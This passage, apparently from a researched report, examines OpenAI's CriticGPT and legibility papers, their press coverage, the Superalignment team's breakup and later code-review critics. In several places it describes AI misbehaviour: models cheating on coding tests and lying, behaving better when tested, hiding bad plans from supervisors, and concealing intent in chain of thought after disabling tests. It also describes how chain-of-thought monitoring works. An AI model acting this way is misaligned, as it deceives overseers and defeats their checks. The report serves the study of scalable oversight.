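In its CriticGPT announcement, OpenAI credited five of the paper's six authors, all but Leike. It also thanked Brockman, its president, whom the researchers had not thanked in the paper. OpenAI had thanked both Leike and Sutskever in its interpretability announcement in early June, and three weeks after the CriticGPT announcement it listed Leike among the contributors to the legibility work. It therefore had no general rule against crediting people who had left, and the omission may have been an oversight.

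The announcement also leaves out the link between CriticGPT and the team's plan. McAleese and colleagues had studied code partly because OpenAI's "mainline plan" was to build an alignment research assistant, and people would need some way to check the programs it wrote. They also chose code because faulty code from current models can compromise real systems, and because it is easier to tell whether a bug is real than whether a conversation is good.

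In the announcement, OpenAI presented CriticGPT mainly as a tool for improving ChatGPT's training data. As ChatGPT improves, its mistakes become more subtle, and the people rating its answers find them harder to notice. OpenAI added that this could make it increasingly difficult to align models that know more than any person who could give feedback. But it did not explain that CriticGPT might one day help people supervise an AI system doing alignment research.

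### What the press made of the announcements

Several journalists struggled with the 60% figure. The Decoder's *CriticGPT* said that people using the tool assessed ChatGPT's code better in 60% of cases, which is close to OpenAI's own wording. heise online's *CriticGPT* said that they performed "60 percent better", which is a different claim because OpenAI's figure measures how often people did better, not by how much.

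Tom's Guide reported the figure as OpenAI had, but the research does not support its headline, *AI is better at fixing itself than with human help*. CriticGPT reviewed code but did not fix it, and people improved its critiques by removing false claims. Tom's Guide also said OpenAI believed users could now be more confident in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI did not claim this in the announcement, and it had only begun preparing to use critics in training.

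SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) called the results "impressive" and correctly reported that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It attributed this partly to CriticGPT raising fewer nitpicks and false alarms, but OpenAI had given that explanation for why contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, also 63% of the time. Human reviewers raised far fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT did.

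SiliconANGLE reported several of the limitations and quoted a sceptical analyst, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research. Mueller pointed out that CriticGPT still needed human supervision, so it was unclear whether it would make testers any faster. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of reviews rather than how many a contractor could complete in a day, so their results don't settle this question.

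Coverage of the legibility paper focused on trust. SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote that the approach was meant to make AI reliable enough for the most critical uses, and The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* suggested that it could expand the use of AI in critical fields. Both articles follow OpenAI's emphasis, but the only evidence came from grade-school maths. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the method would "remove reliance on human judgement", but OpenAI had claimed only to reduce that reliance.

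VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024) included an interview with Kirchner and Chen. Chen said the method "has potential to align future models that are more intelligent than humans", but also called it only one component of trustworthiness. VentureBeat quoted the researchers as saying that solutions that are harder for small verifiers to detect are also harder for people to detect. The article therefore described the sneaky prover more accurately than OpenAI's announcement did, although it left out the warning about the pilot study.

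SiliconANGLE and The Decoder covered CriticGPT, and VentureBeat covered the legibility paper, without mentioning that OpenAI had dissolved the team behind both projects. The articles gave readers no way to connect the projects with the dispute over OpenAI's commitment to safety, even though each paper names the team in a footnote.

### What OpenAI's leaders said, and the later use of the results

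That dispute was only weeks old. Leike had written on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and Altman and Brockman had answered by calling for rigorous testing. OpenAI presented CriticGPT as a tool for finding faults in a current product, which fitted this emphasis on testing well.

The legibility announcement, in July, instead emphasized aligning "future superintelligent AI systems". Earlier, after the departures, Criddle (2024), listed in the bibliography *‘AI safety’ tag*, had written an article with a headline saying that an OpenAI executive "appears to backtrack" on the company's vision of building superintelligence. If OpenAI was becoming more cautious about the word, it did not apply that caution to its research announcements.

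OpenAI continued to promote the legibility result after its authors had left. In its research index, as archived in 2026, OpenAI described prover-verifier games as making AI solutions clearer, easier to verify and "more trustworthy for both humans and machines". The entry omits the loss of accuracy and the restriction to easy maths. OpenAI also equates ease of checking with trustworthiness. A clear solution makes errors easier to find, but a reader has no more reason to trust it until someone has checked it.

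### Publication, continuity or reassurance

No available document records why OpenAI worded the announcements as it did. The company may have been publishing finished research in its usual way. Kirchner told VentureBeat that the researchers had "just wrapped up" the legibility project and wanted to share it quickly so that others could work on the problem. In June 2022, a year before the Superalignment team existed, OpenAI had announced its earlier work on critiques in much the same style. OpenAI first reported that critiques helped people find more flaws, then said the method showed promise for supervising AI on difficult tasks.

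The ambitious language also has a basis in the papers. Kirchner and colleagues wrote in their abstract that legibility training "could help with alignment of superhuman models". McAleese and colleagues ended by arguing that people need methods for rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI may have left out the team's name simply because the team no longer existed and outside readers did not need to know how the company had organised its staff.

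OpenAI may also have wanted to show that its alignment work was continuing. It had said in May that it was integrating the team's members into its other research, and it now presented two of their projects, with plans for further work. In both announcements, it discussed AI systems that people would be unable to evaluate alone, which was the problem the team had set out to solve. If so, the signal was very indirect. OpenAI did not say that the Superalignment researchers were continuing their work in other groups, or repeat the sentence about its "mainline plan", so only people who already knew the history could recognise the connection.

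A more critical interpretation is that OpenAI used the papers to offer more reassurance than the evidence supported. Within two months of former employees accusing it of neglecting safety, it was telling the public that people with its new tool "outperform" others, and that it had a method with particular relevance to superintelligence. The experiments did not show that OpenAI had largely worked out how to supervise systems beyond human ability, but someone who read only these claims might conclude that it had, and that losing the team therefore mattered little. The company's overstatements also mostly favour its methods, and it left out the failure on competition problems and the warning about hidden intentions, two of the findings most relevant to advanced AI.

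OpenAI's best defense is that it published the evidence against such a conclusion. It released papers in which its researchers described failed experiments and flawed studies, and it left some of CriticGPT's most impressive results out of the announcement. It told readers that CriticGPT invents bugs and that even experts using such tools may fail on very complex tasks. It was also not responsible for the worst errors in the press, such as "60 percent better".

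This reply works well for CriticGPT, since anyone who read that announcement to the end would learn what the 60% measured and find several serious reasons for caution. It is less convincing for the legibility paper. OpenAI gave that paper's main limitations half a sentence and got the trend in the sneaky solutions wrong or, at best, described it misleadingly. A writer summarising a technical paper for the public could make the same mistakes out of enthusiasm or haste, without intending to mislead, and ordinary promotion is enough to explain the wording. But whatever the company intended, a reader who concluded that OpenAI could now align superintelligent systems would be mistaken.

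## What departing researchers said about the work

The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly criticised the company rather than the research. Those who wrote about the technical plan still expected AI systems to do much of the work of aligning later systems. They disagreed about whether OpenAI had supported that work and how much methods such as critic models could achieve.

The first four people in the table worked on Superalignment, and the fifth, Schulman, took over its longer-term research after the team ended.

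| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Critiques, then interpretability | 15 February | Lost faith in the company's decisions about AGI |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Generalisation research | April | Reportedly fired for leaking, which he disputes |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of the team | May | A project that mattered to him personally |
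| Jan Leike | Co-leader of the team | May | Disagreement over the company's priorities |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, later head of alignment science | August | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and technical work |

### Leike's complaint and his new job

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that the research had become increasingly hard to do. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and doubted that it was on course to be ready.

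All of these complaints concern OpenAI's choices. Leike called the research "crucial" and objected that the company was making it harder to do. He did not write that he was disappointed with critic models, or that an automated alignment researcher now looked less feasible. He ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving that he believed they could change the company's culture.

On 28 May he joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on three areas from the old team's programme: scalable oversight, automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) thought the job sounded almost identical to his old one at OpenAI.

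When OpenAI announced CriticGPT on 27 June, Leike called it a promising sign for scalable oversight. On his personal website, he lists the CriticGPT paper first among his selected publications and describes his Anthropic team as researching "how to align an automated alignment researcher".

He told TIME that September that the field had made "a lot of good progress in the last year", and gave scalable oversight as his example. He had spent most of that year at OpenAI. He also expected smaller, trusted models to increasingly do the work of aligning larger ones. The old team had studied small models supervising large ones in its generalisation research, and the legibility paper used a small model to check a large one's solutions.

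Leike's continued confidence in the Superalignment plan makes it very unlikely that he resigned because he had stopped believing in the research. But he had designed much of the plan, so his confidence is not independent evidence that it will work.

### The compute that OpenAI had promised

Leike gave no figures for the shortage of compute. On 21 May, Kahn published a more detailed account, drawing on about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew how the team worked. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request extra chips, which the company called "flex" compute, for new projects.

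According to these sources, OpenAI gave the team far less than the promised 20% and routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published its generalisation research in December 2023, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

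The sources disagreed about when the problems began. Five supported Leike's account and said the problems had worsened after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. After that the team no longer had Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If so, the boardroom crisis explains little of the shortage, because OpenAI was already giving the team too little while it was advertising the pledge.

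OpenAI had also never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One source listed several possible readings:

- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% a year for four years
- 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, with most of the compute in the last

Under the first reading, OpenAI broke its promise almost at once. Under the second, a budget well below 20% could still have been on schedule. Under the third, the company could have kept its word while giving the team very little before mid-2026. The low percentage therefore doesn't prove a breach. The rejected requests are better evidence that OpenAI gave the research too few resources, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the company turned down other teams, which Kahn did not report.

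Five US senators, including Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its compute commitment, in a letter that cited Kahn's article (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that it would, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon added that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, rather than for one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company".

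Kwon was right that OpenAI had never reserved all the compute for the Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company had called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But the compute's stated purpose then was to align superintelligence. "Safety" is a much broader category, which can include testing the next product or stopping ChatGPT from answering dangerous questions. By counting that work, OpenAI could reach 20% without devoting any more compute to aligning superintelligence. Kwon and Altman restated the pledge without saying how much compute the company had provided.

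The CriticGPT paper partly fits the complaint, because a limited budget constrained both training and testing. But McAleese and colleagues did not say that anyone had refused them compute, and part of the cost was human labour, which more chips would not have reduced.

### Sutskever's confidence and the exit agreements

The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, gave nearly opposite assessments of OpenAI. Three days before Leike published his criticism, Sutskever expressed confidence that the company would make AGI "both safe and beneficial", Goldman and Kahn reported.

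Sutskever said little about the research in his statement. He did not explain how OpenAI would make AGI safe or mention an automated alignment researcher. Kahn's sources said that he had no access to the team's work after November, so he may not have known how it was going. In June he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which suggests that he still thought the technical problem was solvable but did not want to work on it at OpenAI.

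Departing staff also had a financial reason not to criticise OpenAI. According to Kahn, the company had required them to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they did so, or if they even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork. Kwon later told the senators that OpenAI would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

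Kahn did not report whether Sutskever had signed such an agreement. The terms make praise from people who left before June 2024 less informative. They also help explain why Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, since some feared losing their shares and others feared losing their jobs.

### Saunders: too little time and too few resources

Saunders led the 2022 study of model-written critiques but had moved to other work by the time he resigned. In a short biography on the Alignment Forum, he wrote that he went from critiques to using language models to explain the features, or internal patterns, of other models. He then managed four people who studied how those features work in context, which led to an open-source tool called the "transformer debugger". This work gave him direct knowledge of the Superalignment team, but he left more than four months before OpenAI published CriticGPT.

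In a podcast interview that Tangermann quoted in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, William Saunders said he left OpenAI because he didn't want to end up "working for the Titanic of AI". In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), presented to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September, he wrote that he left because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigour. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its security and stolen GPT-4.

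He was less specific about the research. He told the senators that people train current systems by rewarding them when they "appear to be doing the right thing". He said future systems may find new ways to manipulate their supervisors, or hide bad behaviour until a company deploys them. Those systems would need different methods. The Superalignment team's job was to develop those methods, "but ultimately, we had to figure it out as we went along". He called that a terrifying prospect when the possible harm was catastrophic.

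Working things out along the way is normal in research, and Leike had openly planned to try several methods and measure which worked. Saunders worried about doing this against a deadline. He thought someone might build AGI in as little as three years, and he and other former employees doubted that OpenAI would be ready. He also said that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This agrees with Leike's account, although Saunders had left three months before Leike and did not say how much he had seen himself.

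He proposed institutional changes to the senators: legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after a company deploys a system, and an independent body to oversee the industry. Better oversight methods would not remove the need for these changes, because a company can ignore a warning from a critic model as easily as one from an employee. He did not discuss the automated researcher or say that AI was incapable of helping to align AI.

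### Aschenbrenner: optimism about the method, alarm about the speed

Aschenbrenner wrote the most detailed assessment of the technical plan of any researcher who left. He had worked on the team's generalisation research and co-wrote its December 2023 paper. He disputes the account of his dismissal and says the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback.

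On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays predicting very rapid progress in AI. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he called controlling AI systems much smarter than humans an unsolved but solvable technical problem. He expected developers to "muddle through". They would first combine several imperfect methods to align systems somewhat more capable than people. If they could trust the results, they would then have these systems automate alignment research and solve the rest of the problem.

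This resembles Leike's plan, except that Leike had wanted to align a roughly human-level automated researcher first. Aschenbrenner thought no such system was likely to exist, because AI abilities develop unevenly. By the time a model matches a human researcher at its weakest skill, perhaps long-term planning, it may already write code far better than any person. People would therefore have to supervise work beyond their ability from the beginning.

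He agreed with Leike that evaluation is easier than generation, but he gave a counterexample. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably detect malicious behaviour by GPT-4, even though they would only have to evaluate it, because a large enough difference in ability can cancel out the evaluator's advantage.

Aschenbrenner described critics and prover-verifier games weeks before OpenAI published its papers on them. He expected such methods to help a lot with work that people can understand but that is too long or intricate for them to check alone, such as a program with a million lines of code. He was less optimistic about work that people lack the concepts to follow, for example if a model invented quantum physics and its reviewers knew only Newtonian physics.

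CriticGPT and the legibility study both address the easier case. CriticGPT's reviewers could understand a bug once someone had shown it to them, and the legibility study's contractors knew the arithmetic and only lacked time. Even complete success in both projects would not have solved Aschenbrenner's harder case.

He put more hope in generalisation for that case. A model trained to be honest on questions people can check might remain honest on questions they cannot. He admitted he could be biased, because he had helped introduce this line of research. In the team's experiments, strong models trained by weaker ones had recovered part of the difference in ability.

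He worried most that automated AI research might turn roughly human-level systems into vastly superhuman ones in less than a year, leaving little time to notice that a method had stopped working. He thought alignment research could also fall behind research on making AI more capable, because it has fewer reliable measures of success. Developers would also depend on claims about alignment from systems whose honesty they had not yet established. He expected advanced systems to eventually stop reasoning in words, so researchers would no longer be able to check their written reasoning for signs of deception.

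Much of Aschenbrenner's alarm rests on his forecasts. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that his case for AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If progress were slower, developers would have more time to test each method before depending on it, but they would still face the problem of judging work that people can't understand.

### Schulman and the people who stayed

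Schulman contradicted Leike most directly. He had helped lead the training of the models behind ChatGPT before taking charge of alignment science. When he moved to Anthropic in August, he wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. In a note quoted in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* (Goldman, 2025), he added that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

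Both men may have described their own experience accurately. Leike ran a separate team that had to compete for chips, while Schulman worked closer to the products and took charge only after the public criticism in May. OpenAI may have become more generous by then, or it may always have been more willing to fund alignment research that could be used in ChatGPT. Schulman wrote after the company had promised to stop enforcing most non-disparagement agreements, so his praise deserves more weight than a farewell from early May would. But he was a co-founder describing longtime colleagues, and he gave no figures.

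His later career does not help decide between the two accounts. He left Anthropic after about five months, for reasons that were unclear, and according to Goldman joined a new company founded by Murati. She was one of the executives whom Kahn's sources had linked to the refusals of compute.

OpenAI's internal defenders said more about its organisation than about the research. In a safety update on 21 May, OpenAI (2024) wrote that safety work, including work on far more capable future systems, "has always happened across OpenAI". Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument for spreading the researchers across the company seriously, but thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

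The researchers on the two papers kept mostly to technical matters. Kirchner and Chen discussed the legibility method with VentureBeat in July on OpenAI's behalf, and did not comment on the break-up in the interview. The papers don't say why Edwards and Burda left. McAleese, who was still at OpenAI in late August, came closest to defending the original plan, through the CriticGPT paper, which calls it the company's "mainline plan".

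### Leike's progress report in January 2026

Leike returned to the question in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay he published in January 2026. He wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Early in 2025 he had been nervous because models trained more heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying, and he had written an internal memo about it at Anthropic. By the end of that year he thought the memo had aged badly, because newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google misbehaved much less in tests.

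In these tests, one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will soon be shut down, and a separate model judges what happened. Leike called this the best measure available but "very imperfect". Models may behave better when they recognise a test, though he thought this explained only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

He also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they no longer could, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust, a problem he considered unsolved.

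In his report on scalable oversight, Leike said his team had spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks and had made little progress. He explained in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that these tasks may have no single clear answer. Examples include choosing the better of two responses, or deciding whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long piece of work. He did not know why the research had stalled, but his best guess was that reasoning did not help much with the fuzzy tasks for which his team had reliable answers, so its methods had nothing to improve.

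This is a serious setback for the 2023 plan, because scalable oversight was supposed to help people with exactly such judgements. Leike acknowledged that automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task. He thought researchers could get around the problem by concentrating on the parts of the work they can measure. One of his examples was "performance gap recovered", a score from the Superalignment team's generalisation research:

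PGR = (accuracy of the strong model with weak supervision − accuracy of the weak supervisor) / (accuracy of the strong model with correct answers − accuracy of the weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 75%. An automated researcher could try thousands of training methods and keep those with the highest scores.

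However, the calculation needs correct answers, so like the prover-verifier game, it can show that a method works only in experiments where researchers know the answers. They still have to judge whether the method will work where nobody does. For research without such a score, Leike suggested writing detailed marking criteria and refining them until they were hard for models to exploit. If models lacked the taste to choose good projects, they could try many poor ones and replicate the most interesting results several times.

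A reader replied below the essay that repetition might not be enough. Human science corrects itself partly because independent groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistakes. Their doubtful judgements would also be hard to isolate and check because they would be spread through every stage of the work, from designing the code to choosing what to plot. McAleese and colleagues had made a similar but narrower point, warning that critics could add consistent errors to human ratings.

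Leike nevertheless thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and could run standard experiments mostly on its own. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would have given up, the tools made each remaining person about 11% to 33% more productive. In 2023 Leike had aimed for a hundredfold gain or more, which he expected only when AI did nearly all the work.

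His main argument had barely changed, except that he now wanted a model that people could trust more than themselves to do alignment research. He expected them to understand its work because alignment was their own field. This expectation is hard to reconcile with his report on fuzzy tasks, since a person can follow every step of a research proposal and still misjudge whether it is a good idea.

Others were more cautious about the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic colleague who thanked Leike for his comments agreed that most current models were fairly well aligned, but still considered alignment a hard problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quoted Leike alongside the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%.

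### Where the accounts stood in mid-2024

In mid-2024, Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner agreed that training on human approval would fail once people could no longer judge a system's work, and that nobody yet had a replacement. Leike and Aschenbrenner both wanted AI to do most of the remaining research and thought critic models would help people supervise it. They had worked on the same team, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

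They disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Leike thought people could align a roughly human-level automated researcher and check its work with assistance. Aschenbrenner expected the first useful automated researchers to exceed human ability in some areas, and doubted that assistance would be enough to check ideas people could not understand. Saunders doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, whichever method it used. Sutskever and Schulman expressed confidence in the company but did not say in their farewell notes whether automated alignment research would work.

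The CriticGPT and legibility papers could not show whether Leike or Aschenbrenner was right, because the researchers had tested people on short programs and school maths. To settle the disagreement, experimenters would have had to give people alignment research produced by a system better at it than they were, containing flaws the experimenters already knew about, and count how many of those flaws people found.

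## What became of critic models and legibility training

OpenAI took well over a year to put a critic model into everyday use. By late 2025, a more capable successor to CriticGPT was reviewing every proposed code change inside the company. Legibility training had less direct influence. Two academic researchers found a way to avoid nearly all of the accuracy loss it caused, but OpenAI chose to leave its models' reasoning unsupervised so that people could monitor it.

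### From CriticGPT to a working code reviewer

In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to build critics into its process for collecting human ratings. In December 2025 Maja Trębacz, who had devised CriticGPT's search procedure, and colleagues described a new tool for software developers on the company's alignment blog. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had influenced this work but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They were discussing a tool for developers, so contractors may still have used CriticGPT when rating ChatGPT's answers. However, the post does not mention any such use, although it would have been a natural place to report that OpenAI had carried out its plan.

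The new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It comments on pull requests, the changes that programmers submit for approval before adding them to a shared program. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a question and a short answer, the Codex reviewer can search all of a project's files and run the code to check a suspected problem. This addresses one of the main limitations of the 2024 research.

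People rated AI comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects to measure how much it helped to give the model the whole project and let it run code. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With the added access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

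Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted its comments to have the highest possible value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 10 minutes of work. A comment about a serious bug that would take an hour to repair later is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a small flaw that would take 6 minutes to repair later needs more than about a 94% chance. A reviewer following this rule will flag serious bugs even when unsure, but will rarely comment on minor ones.

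McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would be best for training. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that training and everyday review need different balances, and therefore different models. In their view, automated checks used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the programmer intended. The post reports no experiment testing this view of training. Oversensitive checks could still do harm if they repeatedly penalize the same kind of correct code, because the model being trained would learn to avoid writing it.

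### What developers do with the comments

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz said it also covered all of the company's internal pull requests. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to them were positive.

These figures come from a more realistic setting than the preference rates for CriticGPT. In 2024, contractors compared critiques of code they would never use, while these developers were deciding what to do with their own programs. But a developer may change code because of a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct one about something unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but they gave no figures and did not compare similar teams with and without the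 reviewer. The models writing the code may also have improved over the same period. The figures therefore don't show whether critiques help people tell correct programs from incorrect ones, and critiques from an early critic had not helped them do so in the 2024 competition experiment.

The researchers called over-reliance a serious risk, because teams might treat a review without comments as proof that their code is safe. The emphasis on avoiding false alarms makes that mistake more dangerous, because a reviewer that reports only high-confidence problems will also leave some real bugs unreported.

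The post also has evidence on Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The researchers took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave the new reviewer different amounts of computing power to find them again. It caught a large share even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. This makes sense because writing a change can require a broad search for something that works, while rejecting one may take a single well-chosen test. But the experiment included only bugs that a model had already found, so it doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers never find.

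The reviewer did somewhat worse on code written by Codex than on code written by people. When the researchers reduced its computing power, its ability to find known bugs fell faster for Codex's code. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written alone, and authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues saw no sign that oversight was becoming meaningfully weaker, though they acknowledged having no direct way to measure whether the model was learning to get around its own checks.

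The concern is reasonable because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code in Codex. If the model misunderstands a library when writing code, it may make the same mistake when reviewing. Kirchner and colleagues found a related problem in 2024, when training with a verifier as large as the prover did not make the verifier more robust.

### Reports of a "universal verifier"

In 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on a "universal verifier", a model that automatically rates answers during reinforcement learning and could easily be taken for a new form of the legibility project's verifier. The claim seems to come from a single article in The Information, Palazzolo and Woo's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, which later reports repeat without independently confirming it. In its own account of GPT-5's training, OpenAI wrote that the models had learned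 to reason through reinforcement learning, which is compatible with the report but does not confirm it.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that automated graders help to train OpenAI's coding models. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI stated that the company uses automated checks, which they called reward models, when it trains models to write code. This is close to what McAleese and colleagues had hoped critics would do, although in 2024 the critic was supposed to advise a person who made the final judgement.

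Neither account shows that OpenAI used prover-verifier games. That method needs a prover that writes solutions and sometimes tries to fool a weaker verifier. A powerful verifier with extra information about the task may be very good at recognising correct answers, but in 2024, training with a verifier as large as the prover did not produce readable solutions.

### A translator for solutions that are hard to read

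The clearest technical successor to the legibility paper came from outside OpenAI. Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, divided the prover's work between two models. They trained a "solver" only to get correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the "translator", rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division to reduce the legibility tax.

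The translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In the sneaky role, it has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee proved that at the game's equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts all of the translator's correct solutions and rejects all of its incorrect ones. Their theorem, like the 2024 one, describes ideal players.

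They tested the method on one dataset, GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school maths problems. They trained the verifier on half of 16,000 problems and the solver and translator on the other half. The solver and translator started from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a model about a fifth that size. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

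| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lost about one problem in a thousand, so by this measure the legibility tax almost disappeared. The design nearly guarantees that result. The translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it, and training penalizes it for changing that answer. It kept the answer 99.8% of the time, which shows that it had learned to copy reliably.

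The comparison with the ordinary game also exaggerates the benefit. The tax was about 20 percentage points in OpenAI's experiment but almost 35 in Kim and Lee's version. Kim and Lee had changed several details of the training and stopped it after four rounds, because the sneaky prover could no longer make its solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's. They also noted that the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, and that this could have been another main cause of the tax. If so, letting one model reason before writing might remove much of the tax without a separate translator.

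Kim and Lee did not test whether the translations are easier for people to check, which is what matters most. They observed that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows why a short solution can be harder to check. In this example, a librarian lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 168. By the eighth round, the faithful translator calculated that 126 books were borrowed today, then gave the answer 168 without writing down the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps but gave the answer 126. Neither solution includes the addition that would show a reader which answer is right.

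Readers can easily add 42 and 126 themselves, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one they most need to see. The example shows that a solution can satisfy a small verifier without giving people a complete argument, though one example doesn't prove that the method usually leaves such gaps.

The reward has a further weakness when the solver is wrong. The faithful translator must still keep the wrong answer, and Kim and Lee intended the reward to discourage it from making that answer convincing. But with the settings they used, a translation with a below-average verifier score lost 2 points and a more convincing one lost fewer. The reward therefore did little to train the translator to make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

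### Why OpenAI tries to leave the reasoning alone

While the Superalignment researchers were training models to write clearer solutions, others at OpenAI were working on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described the thinking behind this work in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026. He wrote that the first results to convince him the approach would scale came in mid-2023, around the time OpenAI announced the Superalignment team.

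He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in situations unlike those in their training. The company rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan from anyone reading its chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good. It also wanted to make it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its reasoning.

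The 2024 legibility method rewarded the chain of thought itself, and Kirchner and colleagues had warned that this could teach a model to hide its intent. Suppose a model has to repair a program and can pass the tests by disabling them. If it writes that plan in its chain of thought, a monitor can catch it. If developers then penalize such sentences during training, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent.

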